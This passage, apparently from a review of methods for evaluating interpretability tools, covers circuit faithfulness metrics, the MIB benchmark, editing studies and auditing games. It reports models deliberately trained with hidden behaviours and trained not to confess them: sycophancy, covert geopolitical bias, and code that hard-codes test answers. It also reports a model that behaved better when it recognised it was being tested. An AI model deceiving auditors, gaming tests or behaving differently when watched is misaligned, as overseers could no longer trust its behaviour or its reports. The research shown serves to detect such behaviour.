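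- Mean ablation uses its average output over related sentences. Suppose this is 0 for A and 0.5 for B.
- Swapped-input ablation uses its output on a matching sentence in which Mary's name occurs twice. A now contributes −3, and B still contributes 1 because the wording is the same.

| Ablation | Circuit's score | Empty circuit's score | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 3 | 0 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
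| Mean | 3.5 | 0.5 | 3/3.5 = 0.86 |
| Swapped input | 4 | −2 | 6/6 = 1 |

The circuit is the same in every row. Under zero ablation it has to account for the whole preference for Mary, but under swapped-input ablation it only has to account for the part that depends on whose name occurs twice.

### How much the 87% depended on the method

Wang and colleagues' 87% figure for the indirect object circuit is a simpler ratio, the circuit's score divided by the full model's. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. They then recalculated the 87% figure with other reasonable procedures.

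Swapped-input ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating at every token position gave lower scores than ablating at specific ones. Ablating individual edges gave higher scores than ablating whole heads. The version closest to the circuit that Wang and colleagues described, with specific edges at specific positions, had a median score well over 100%, meaning its output favoured the right name more strongly than GPT-2 small's does. Other combinations gave scores below zero. Averaging each prompt's percentage also gave a higher result than averaging first and then dividing.

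Miller and colleagues then showed that the choice of ablation can change which circuit is correct. They used Tracr, a program that compiles a short algorithm into the weights of a small transformer, so researchers know how the network works. One such network computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". An edge from its input to an attention head supplies only token positions, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the circuit must include the edge, but swapped-input ablation replaces the information with an identical copy, so the circuit can omit the edge.

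Three discovery algorithms appeared to make mistakes when earlier researchers graded them against the correct circuit under zero ablation, although the algorithms themselves relied on swapped inputs. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the algorithms to score edges and graded all three against the correct circuit under swapped inputs. All three recovered it perfectly.

A faithfulness score needs to be reported with the ablation used to compute it. Miller and colleagues suggest choosing the ablation by deciding what the circuit should explain. A researcher can use zero ablation to include whatever makes GPT-2 output a name at all, or mean ablation to study only what determines which name it outputs.

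### Testing published circuits against an ideal

A score of 0.87 has no obvious pass mark. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, proposed three strict tests with yes-or-no results:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit should be about as likely to score above the full model as below it. The team allowed anything from 40% to 60%.
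- Independence: once researchers remove the circuit, the scores of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's scores.
- Minimality: every edge should matter. The team added random paths to the circuit, and required each original edge to have a larger effect than at least 90% of the added ones.

They applied the tests to two Tracr circuits and four that researchers had found in trained transformers. One of those four, the docstring circuit, completes variable names in the documentation of Python code.

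| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction, small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring, small transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The equivalence test counts how often the circuit outscores the model but ignores the size of the difference. A circuit that scored 0.01 below the model on every prompt would therefore fail, while one with large errors in both directions could pass. Passing is also weaker evidence than it seems, because in all three tests the circuit is presumed ideal until the data show otherwise. This makes the tests easier to pass with a small dataset. The team did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real fault.

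The minimality failures are easier to interpret. The team could remove about half of the edges in the Greater-Than circuit and about 20% of those in the indirect object circuit without making either less faithful.

Shi and colleagues also ran a more forgiving test, comparing the circuits with random ones. The two GPT-2 circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. The induction and docstring circuits beat random circuits containing 30% of the edges. All four therefore do better than a random selection of edges, even though none is ideal.

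Removing a circuit was a poor test by itself. With swapped-input ablation, removing either GPT-2 circuit did more damage than ablating the whole model. This did not happen with zero ablation, and Shi and colleagues warn that the swapped-input result is sensitive to dataset artefacts.

### A shared benchmark for circuits

These studies tested individual circuits. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares the methods that find them. All entrants use the same prompts and the same swapped input for each prompt, and an online leaderboard scores entries on a private test set. The benchmark covers four tasks: indirect object identification, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B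 and Llama-3.1 8B.

In the circuit track, a method ranks all the model's edges. The benchmark builds circuits of ten sizes from the ranking, from 0.1% of the edges up to the full model, and plots faithfulness against size. Two measures summarise the curve:

- The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve. Higher is better.
- The integrated circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect.

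CPR and CMD differ when a circuit outperforms the full model, which can happen if the circuit leaves out components that make the right answer less likely. For example, one method's circuits might have a faithfulness of 1 at every size from 20% of the edges upwards, while a second method's have 1.5 at 20% and 50%, falling to 1 for the full model. If both curves start at 0, the first method has a CPR of 0.90 and a CMD of 0.10, and the second has a CPR of 1.23 and a CMD of 0.43. The second method is therefore better by CPR but worse by CMD, where lower is better. Mueller and colleagues recommend CPR for finding the components that help with a task and CMD for explaining everything the model does on it, including its mistakes.

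Both areas measure circuit size on a linear scale, so half the range each one covers is circuits with more than 50% of the edges. If the faithfulness of random circuits stays at 0 until they contain half the edges, then rises steadily to 1, their CMD is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, which is the benchmark's figure for random circuits on the indirect object task in GPT-2. A method whose circuits failed completely up to 1% of the edges and were perfect from 2% upwards would have a CMD below 0.02. In GPT-2 small, 1% is still more than 300 edges, which is a lot for a person to interpret.

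### Which circuit methods did best

Mueller and colleagues also trained a small model to implement a known circuit for the indirect object task, following the earlier InterpBench project. Because they knew which edges belonged to the circuit, they could measure accuracy directly. They used AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random edge from the circuit above a random edge from outside it. Random guessing should score 0.5.

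| Method | Known circuit (AUROC, higher is better) | Indirect object, GPT-2 (CMD) | Indirect object, Qwen (CMD) | Colour questions, Qwen (CMD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG, varying the inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, varying the activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
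| Learned mask over edges | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Attribution patching of whole nodes | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

EAP-IG did best on average over both measures. It has two versions, and the one described in the previous section varies the inputs. The other varies the activations at each layer, and was about as good on CMD but slower. The ranking was less clear on harder tasks. On the more difficult science questions with Llama, plain EAP did better than both versions of EAP-IG, with a CMD of 0.18 against 0.22 and 0.37.

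Methods that rank whole nodes did badly partly because the benchmark counts each included node as all of its outgoing edges, so these methods reach the size limit quickly.

Exact patching's poor results are surprising, because EAP and EAP-IG only approximate it. Mueller and colleagues point out that it ran on fewer examples because it is so slow, and that it measures the effect of each edge alone, which may not predict the effect of removing many edges at once. Neither reason clearly explains its score of 0.28 on the known circuit. Noise should pull that score towards 0.5, whereas 0.28 means that the method tended to rank the circuit's edges below the others, so reversing its ranking would have scored 0.72.

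A method's score on the known circuit also predicts its scores in the other columns poorly. EAP with mean ablation scored 0.78 on the known circuit, better than EAP with swapped inputs, but it did worse on GPT-2, with a CMD of 0.29 compared with 0.03. The known-circuit column covers only one model, and a random ranking scored 0.06 away from the expected 0.5, so small differences in that column may be noise.

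### Finding a variable

The benchmark's second track tests whether a method can find where a model represents a particular quantity, such as the carried one in 17 + 25. If a method has located the carry, copying it from 30 + 47, which has no carried one, into 17 + 25 should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the interchange-intervention accuracy described earlier, the proportion of such swaps that change the answer as predicted. The indirect object task uses a similar score based on logits.

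Mueller and colleagues compared several ways to divide up an activation. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a set of directions so that swapping them has the predicted effect. The other methods start from existing units, such as an SAE's features or the activation's raw dimensions, and learn which of them to swap. The baseline swaps the whole activation. These are average accuracies across layers, in percent:

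| Variable and model | DAS | Raw dimensions | SAE features | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right choice, Gemma | 77 | 63 | 51 | 44 |
| Position of the right choice, Llama | 77 | 66 | 58 | 46 |
| Continent of a city, Gemma | 75 | 66 | 64 | 48 |
| Country of a city, Llama | 58 | 53 | 50 | 47 |
| Carry in addition, Llama | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 |
| Carry in addition, Gemma | 31 | 33 | 32 | 29 |

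The SAE features did no better than the raw dimensions, and usually worse. This is a direct comparison on a task that SAE users care about, because a feature that matched a concept should be easy to swap. The comparison doesn't test how well SAEs find concepts that nobody named in advance.

DAS had an advantage because it trains on the quantity the benchmark measures. Its lead over raw dimensions still suggests that networks store these variables in directions that combine many dimensions.

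High scores at the best layer can be trivial. In tests of locating the letter of the correct multiple-choice answer, swapping the whole activation was 100% accurate at some layer in both Gemma and Llama. By the last layers, the activation may already contain the finished answer, so copying it would change the output regardless of the steps that came before.

No method located the carry well, and the results for Gemma were no better than chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not use a carry at all, or may encode it in a way that these methods can't isolate. A low score could therefore mean either that the method failed or that the hypothesis about the model was wrong.

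### The shared task and later results

In 2025, the organisers of BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, invited researchers to compete on the benchmark. Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track, and one team entered two methods in the variable track. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports gains in both tracks.

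One team combined the edge scores from several methods. Its best ensemble had a CPR of 2.43 on the indirect object task in GPT-2, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG. Another team dropped edges whose effects changed sign between samples, using the filter described in the previous section. It had the best or joint-best CMD on several tasks, though the margins were tiny because the baselines were already close to 0. On GPT-2, it scored 0.02 and EAP-IG scored 0.03. On colour questions with Llama, it did much worse, scoring 0.45 against EAP-IG's 0.14. The team also changed two other steps in selecting edges, so these scores don't isolate the filter's effect.

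Arad and colleagues found no clear winner and conclude that the best method depends on the measure. A single method can even use different circuits for the two measures. On GPT-2, EAP-IG's circuits have an average faithfulness of 1.85 for CPR, but their faithfulness stays within 0.03 of 1 on average for CMD. The same circuits can't produce both results, so the two scores must describe different selections of edges, presumably the most positive edges for CPR and the largest of either sign for CMD.

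In the variable track, adding non-linear functions to DAS raised its average accuracy at isolating a city's country in Llama from 58% to 70%. Arad and colleagues caution that the extra flexibility may let the method learn the variable itself rather than find it in the model, which Sutter and colleagues showed can happen with random networks. The benchmark has no null test that would rule this out. On the carry variable, which the model may not represent, the simpler of the two new methods scored 53%, about the same as DAS.

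Later work has changed the rankings, but no method clearly leads. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reported that RelP had the best CMD on three of five Llama tasks and the second-best on the other two, compared with the benchmark's original results. In October, *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compared its own method, JuntaLearner, with MAttr on twelve combinations of model and task, and the ranking depended on the measure. MAttr had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits outperformed the full models. JuntaLearner did better on CMD, where lower is better, averaging about 0.24. MAttr averaged about 0.92, which is worse than random edge rankings scored in the original benchmark.

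### Does knowing where a fact is help to change it?

Another way to check whether a tool has found the right component is to edit that component. If a layer stores the fact that Paris is in France, that layer should be the best place to overwrite the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completed correctly.

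They located each fact with causal tracing. This method adds noise to the subject of the sentence ("Paris"), so the model no longer gives the right answer. It then restores the original activations in a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns. They edited the facts with ROME, which makes a small change to the weights of one MLP, and measured how much the probability of a chosen false answer rose.

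Tracing was almost no help in choosing where to edit. In a regression, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, ROME's default, edits worked slightly less well on facts that tracing located there more strongly (correlation of −0.13).

ROME may have been too successful for a fair test. Its success rate averaged above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which leaves little for tracing to predict. Hase and colleagues also repeated the analysis with three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. On average, the choice of layer then explained 58.5% of the variation, leaving far more for tracing to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. It helped most when the goal was to make the model produce the right answer from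 the noisy input, which closely resembles tracing itself.

Hase and colleagues don't conclude that tracing is wrong. Tracing shows which activations carry a fact, and these need not be in the layers where editing the weights can change the answer. Information builds up over many layers, so an edit in one layer may override what others contribute. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the fact was stored in the edited layer. The study tested only short factual sentences and two models of modest size.

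Researchers still commonly locate a behaviour in a model before trying to change it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) organise *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of more than 200 papers, around this practice. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), on the pitfalls of relying on a fixed map while training continues, describes circuit discovery as a way to choose which parameters to update. Hase and colleagues' results suggest making the same change in places the tool did not select, as a simple control for such work.

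### An illusion in subspace patching

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) offers one explanation for the editing results. Researchers often patch only one direction within an activation, because networks seem to store features as directions. The paper shows that such a patch can change the output as if it had replaced a feature, even when the model does not normally use that direction.

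Their simplest example has three hidden units. For an input x, the units hold (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the network returns x. The first unit has no effect on the output, and the second could affect it but is always 0, so only the third carries x to the output.

Now patch the direction that points equally along the first two units, copying its value from an input of 5 into a run on 1:

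1. The two runs have hidden values (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1).
2. Along the patched direction, they differ only because of the first unit. Copying the value across adds 2 to each of the first two units.
3. The patched run now has (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The patch used a difference in the disconnected unit to switch on the dormant one. The network now behaves as if its input were 5, which misleadingly suggests that the patched direction carries the input.

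Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to find a direction in the layer 8 MLP that seemed to encode which name came first. That MLP turns 3,072 hidden activations into 768 outputs, so at least three-quarters of its hidden dimensions are disconnected. The table gives the average fall in the model's preference for the right name after each patch. A fall of more than 100% means the preference reversed on average.

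| What they patched | Fall in preference |
|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% |
| MLP direction | 46.7% |
| MLP direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% |
| Residual stream direction | 140.7% |
| Residual stream direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% |

Patching one direction in the MLP had a large effect, although patching the whole MLP slightly helped the model. Most of that effect disappeared when the disconnected part of the direction was removed, even though that part could not have influenced the output by itself. The direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect under the same test. It lies between the heads that detect the position of the repeated name and the heads that use that position, and Makelov and colleagues regard it as a genuine representation.

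They also show that patching one direction is roughly equivalent to a small weight edit of the kind ROME makes. Such an edit could therefore work by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that never stored the fact, which would explain why ROME succeeds in almost every layer.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition of an illusion is too broad. They show that it can include explanations most people would find intuitive and desirable, so the test may reject good explanations. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

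The toy network partly supports the objection. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that if they describe its hidden layer in rotated coordinates, the "illusory" direction takes the role of the genuine one, so the distinction is artificial in this network. They reply that in a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the model. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether an explanation should respect the model's division into components.

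A researcher can use both controls without settling that question, and patching the whole component or patching the direction without its disconnected part takes little extra work. If either removes the effect, the original patch's success is not enough to support a claim that the model normally uses that direction. Most of the benchmark's variable track patches the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider the illusion less likely.

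### What the benchmark leaves open

Researchers can now compare localisation methods on the same prompts, with the same rule for counting edges and the same two summary measures. This is an improvement on 2024, when each study had its own procedure. But the shared tasks cover a narrow set of behaviours. All four have short answers that researchers can mark right or wrong, and two were chosen because earlier studies had already examined them closely. The largest model has 8 billion parameters. A method that does well on these tasks may not do well even on other simple ones. On the word-copying task in the previous section, EAP-IG did far worse than ACDC in the larger models, and ACDC is not among the benchmark's published baselines.

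By convention, the benchmark uses swapped inputs as the ablation for all its scores. This favours methods that also use swapped inputs to find circuits. Mueller and colleagues expected this advantage, and argue that swapped inputs are preferable because they give components only values they actually take. But a researcher who wants to know why GPT-2 outputs a name at all would need a different ablation, under which the methods might rank differently.

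Nobody knows the correct circuit for any of the four language models, so the benchmark can check answers directly only on its small model with a planted circuit. The Tracr example shows that even with a planted circuit, the correct answer may depend on the ablation.

Finding the right components also doesn't show what they do. A method could earn a perfect CMD by listing edges whose roles nobody understands. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that existing circuit benchmarks score only localisation, and builds on InterpBench to test whether AI agents can explain each component's role.

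## Testing whether a tool helps someone predict or find behaviour

To measure a tool's uplift, researchers ask an investigator questions about a model with the tool, and ask an equally capable investigator the same questions without it. They know the right answers, so they can calculate:

uplift = success rate with the tool − success rate without it

The success rate without the tool matters because an investigator can often work out a lot from a model's ordinary output. If an agent finds the right answer 80% of the time with a tool and 80% of the time by just chatting with the model, the tool's uplift is zero.

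### Usefulness and truth

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which argues that researchers should judge their work by tests of this kind. The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and measured progress mainly by how accurately the SAEs reconstructed activations. Some new designs improved that score, but nobody could say how much error was acceptable. The team learned far more from "proxy tasks", which have a checkable result and stand in for a goal that researchers can't yet test directly.

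The DeepMind team's main example is Anthropic's audit of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0% because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. They only partly understood the model. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. The DeepMind team acknowledges that it is hard to tell whether such a change comes from reduced awareness or a side effect of the intervention.

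A tool can also pass an uplift test without describing the model correctly. *Explainable AI works but only when we don't need it* (2023) raises the possibility that explanations improve people's decisions even when they are meaningless. For instance, a doctor who sees a random patch of highlighting on a scan might look again and notice something. Researchers could test for this with a sham tool whose output comes from a different model. If the sham helps as much as the real tool, the benefit doesn't come from the explanation's content. An accurate explanation, on the other hand, may not help if it is too long to read or leaves out what the investigator needs.

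*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that once researchers score their work by task performance, the score replaces understanding as their goal. In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader argues that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the practical effects of their theories. But Google DeepMind's team points out that a task can test understanding directly, for example by asking researchers to find a small change to a prompt that will stop a behaviour. The team also warns against relying too much on any one task. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions could get a perfect score on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

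### Comparisons with simple methods

Even a tool with real uplift may be unnecessary if a cheaper method works as well. *AxBench* (2025) made this comparison for steering, where the aim is to make a model's text include a chosen concept, such as baseball, while it still answers the user's request. A language model rates each text from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

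score = 3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

A text rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, while one rated 2, 2 and 0 scores 0. If steering is so strong that it ruins the grammar, the text therefore scores 0, however often it mentions baseball.

The benchmark's main finding was that even simple baselines outperform SAEs. Asking the model to include the concept worked much better than raising the activity of an SAE feature. SAEs also did worse than LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that adds a small set of trainable weights.

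In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly reversed this result. The original test relied on features with automatically written labels and applied the same steering strength to all of them. Jørgensen and Hansen instead looked for features whose activity matched the tags users had put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums, kept the 50 best matches, and chose a separate strength for each. On several forums, SAE steering of Gemma-2-9B then came close to the published LoRA score, though prompting still did better.

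The LoRA score and the new SAE scores are not directly comparable, because the LoRA score comes from the benchmark's original concepts and the SAE scores come from forum tags, which may be easier. Prompting also scored higher on the tags than on the original concepts, so LoRA might have too. The choice of features still clearly mattered, since the selected features steered better than random ones even when both kept their original labels. Some SAE features are therefore good for steering, but an SAE may not have one for every concept a user wants.

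Simple methods have also performed well compared with SAEs in probing. Google DeepMind's team had predicted that a probe built on a few SAE features would generalise better to unfamiliar data, because an interpretable classifier should be more robust. They report that this was mostly false. They gave SAE research a lower priority as a result, but still consider SAEs useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

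### From human teams to AI investigators

Auditing games test that kind of discovery. One group of researchers plants a behaviour in a model, and others try to find it without being told what it is. In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran a game in which the model's hidden objective was to get high scores from the automated system that rates answers during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found it.

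The teams used SAEs among several other techniques, so their success doesn't show what any one tool contributed. Four teams are also too few to give a precise success rate, and a team can't play again once it knows the answer.

AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI agent, so researchers can repeat the game as often as they like. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering the user, secretly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and writing code that passes tests only because it contains the expected answers. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by fine-tuning the model on conversations that demonstrate it and, separately, on 40,000 synthetic documents that describe it.

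Many of these models confessed when someone asked about hidden behaviours, so the team also trained them not to confess. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) taught them to imitate answers with the confession removed. A stronger method, KTO, also penalised the original confessions. Combining two ways of planting each behaviour with two ways of preventing confessions gave four models per behaviour, 56 in total.

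The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target model, and in most configurations it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another model judged whether any of them was right. The team ran the test 16 times with each target in each of 13 tool configurations, including chat alone.

Three of the tools only change how the agent prompts the target. The agent can write the first words of the target's reply (prefilling), have the target write the user's next message (user sampling), or have it continue plain text outside the chat format (text completion). In the "scaffolded" versions, a second model writes many varied prompts for the agent. Another tool gives the agent transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing system.

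Five white-box tools, including SAEs, use the target's activations. The logit lens converts activations from the middle of the network into the words they would predict. Activation oracles are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The other two tools are steering vectors, one meant to make the target more honest and one derived from prompts that lead to confessions.

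| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |

The best tools therefore need no access to the model's internals. However, the agent's limit of 25,000 tokens didn't include tool output, so the scaffolded tools also benefited from extra prompts from another model. The success rates are also somewhat inflated because wrong guesses weren't penalised. Running the agent on the original Llama would show how often ten generic guesses happen to include one of the planted behaviours.

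The white-box tools' average uplift depended on how the team had trained the target:

| How the behaviour was planted | Training against confession | Average uplift of the five white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | SFT | +0.9 points |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | KTO | −3.8 points |

Over all 56 models, these figures average almost exactly zero, largely because honesty steering lowered the success rate by 13 points. The other four white-box tools must have raised it by about 3 points on average. Activation oracles and the confession-based vector did best, while SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any type of target.

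### When good evidence doesn't help

SAEs helped in some cases. One planted behaviour was scepticism about proposed AI regulation. On the version planted with documents and trained with SFT, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and 8 of 16 with SAEs. The SAE showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. But the agent found the behaviour in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 each with scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion.

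In other cases, tools produced relevant evidence that the agent failed to use. On the model that hard-codes test answers, SAE features referred to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code and didn't check for hard-coded answers.

Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, and give two other reasons for it. Agents often ignored a tool, and they never used text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Tools could also distract agents. Models under honesty steering often falsely admitted to misbehaviour, and the agent then followed those leads. Agents given Petri transcripts questioned the target only about a third as often as agents without them.

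An uplift score therefore describes a tool as used by a particular investigator. A more capable agent than Haiku 4.5 might make better use of the SAE features, but it might also find more behaviours through chat alone, so the uplift could rise or fall.

### The same behaviour, trained in differently

The AuditBench models differ both in how strongly they show their behaviours and in how researchers trained them, and either difference could make a behaviour easier to find. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They built 61 model organisms from two small models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, with three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military discussions.

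The team trained each quirk into models using up to seven methods, then adjusted the learning rate and amount of data until the versions showed the quirk about equally often. On new prompts, nearly all versions showed it at a rate within 6 percentage points of a reference version's. The team also checked that the models rarely showed the quirk on unrelated prompts, and excluded a group whose quirk was too easy to guess from ordinary output.

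Most of the methods fine-tune a finished model, as AuditBench does. To make the reference version more realistic, the team put the quirk into the data for one of OLMo's original training stages, direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which a model learns to prefer one answer over another. They also trained 96 more models by distillation, in which a "student" model learns from a "teacher" model's answers. Each student started from the other base model, so an OLMo teacher had a Gemma student.

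To test activation oracles, the team collected activations on prompts unrelated to the quirk. A language model that didn't know the quirk then tried to name it from the oracle's descriptions. Although the models showed their quirks about equally often, the success rates varied widely:

| Type of model organism | Success with activation oracles |
|---|---|
| Trained directly, all methods | 41.1% |
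| Quirk built into the original DPO stage | 10.8% |
| Student of a teacher trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Student of a teacher trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Student of a DPO teacher | 5.6% |

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning data often has an unnatural style, which leaves traces that the tools can detect. A student learns from the teacher's ordinary answers instead, so it may not pick up those traces.

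The ranking of training methods changed with the quirk, the tool and the base model. Mixing in unrelated training data, which earlier work had recommended to make organisms more realistic, had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, it made the quirk harder to find in two, easier in two and about equally hard in four. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, but the team checked this only for the cake facts, which were hard to find anyway, so the scores had less room to vary.

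The tools generally did best when they could compare the organism with the model it came from. An auditor of a frontier model often has no earlier version without the suspected behaviour, so the scores in the table probably overstate how well the same tools would do in such an audit. The organisms are also small and have trivial quirks, which limits how far the results can be used to predict anything about larger models.

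### Damaged model organisms

Some of the variation may come from damage that training does to the organisms. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, October 2026) argues that researchers should check that an organism not only shows the planted behaviour but also keeps the original model's knowledge and conversational ability, writes similar reasoning, and has activations that don't make the behaviour obvious.

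They applied these checks to 19 of the quirk models. The logit lens found more quirk-related words in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76) and conversational ability (0.61). They found a similar pattern in a set of models with hidden decision rules, such as one for when to recommend buying a car. Retraining 80 of these models with DPO restored much of what the original training had damaged, and the logit lens improved most on the models that recovered most.

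This seems to contradict Szablewski and colleagues, who found that more realistic training made quirks harder to detect. But the two teams mean different things by "realistic". Szablewski and colleagues imitated how a quirk might arise during normal training, and their result rests mainly on activation oracles and steering. Wang, Bau and Wallace measured how closely the finished organism resembles the original model, and their result is about the logit lens. In Szablewski and colleagues' study, the logit lens was also an exception to the pattern on Italian food.

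A third experiment suggests that no simple correction will work. Wang, Bau and Wallace trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to give biased answers to medical questions. The three biases were to choose rheumatoid arthritis more often for women, aggressive treatment for younger patients, and lower doses for Asian patients. An AI auditor then investigated 163 of these models.

For the racial bias, the Jacobian lens, a variant of the logit lens, revealed more in models with more medical knowledge (correlation of 0.49). For the gender bias, it revealed less in models with better conversational ability (correlation of −0.40). Many of the 163 models were trained with the same few methods at different settings, so they provide less independent evidence than 163 unrelated models would.

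How much the tools helped also depended on the bias. SAEs, the Jacobian lens and honesty steering all helped the auditor find the racial bias, but honesty steering made the auditor worse at finding the age bias. Without tools, the auditor's success correlated strongly (0.79) with how often the model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning, so white-box tools add little when a model openly explains its bias.

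For future organisms, Wang, Bau and Wallace recommend training with DPO and then moving the weights part of the way back towards the original model:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights

In an example with the age bias, the model gave biased answers about as often at q = 0.8 as at q = 1, and its medical accuracy and reasoning were closer to the original model's. At q = 0.6 and below, the bias was too weak to use.

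### Predicting the effect of an edit

When researchers plant a behaviour in a model, they know what a tool should find, but real models acquire their behaviours in other ways. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) introduced a test that uses behaviours nobody planted. It measures whether a tool helps an investigator predict how changing the prompt will change the model's response.

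In one example, Gemma-3-27B explains a short program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The names suggest that "max" is the largest number the function can return, but the code adds "min" to the result, so the function can return larger numbers. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

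An automated system finds such cases and turns them into test questions:

1. It gives the model thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and samples 30 responses to each.
2. An AI investigator, Claude Opus 4.6, picks out unexpected behaviours that occur in at least 30% of the responses.
3. The investigator edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways to find the cause. After each edit, the system samples 30 new responses and another model counts how many show the behaviour.
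4. A judge checks how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation, and the system discards weak cases.

The system then writes up to four claims from each case. Each claim is that a particular edit changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and the system drops claims in between. False claims are still plausible, because the investigator thought those edits worth testing. The labels come from measured responses, so they don't depend on the investigator's explanation being right.

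The researchers also removed claims with a vague cause, claims where the edit changed several things at once, and claims whose result they couldn't reproduce. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma and 1,497 about the smaller model Qwen3-8B.

A second AI agent, the predictor, reads the original conversation and a claim, and estimates the probability that the claim is true. The baseline predictor sees nothing else. The others can also use one tool up to five times:

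- An activation oracle answers the predictor's questions about part of the conversation.
- A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) describes the activation at each chosen token in ordinary words.
- An SAE lists the 15 most active features at each chosen token, with their descriptions.

The score is AUROC, which here measures how well the predictor ranks true claims above false ones. These are the results for Gemma with predictors from three companies:

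| What the predictor can use | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| Plus activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| Plus NLA | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
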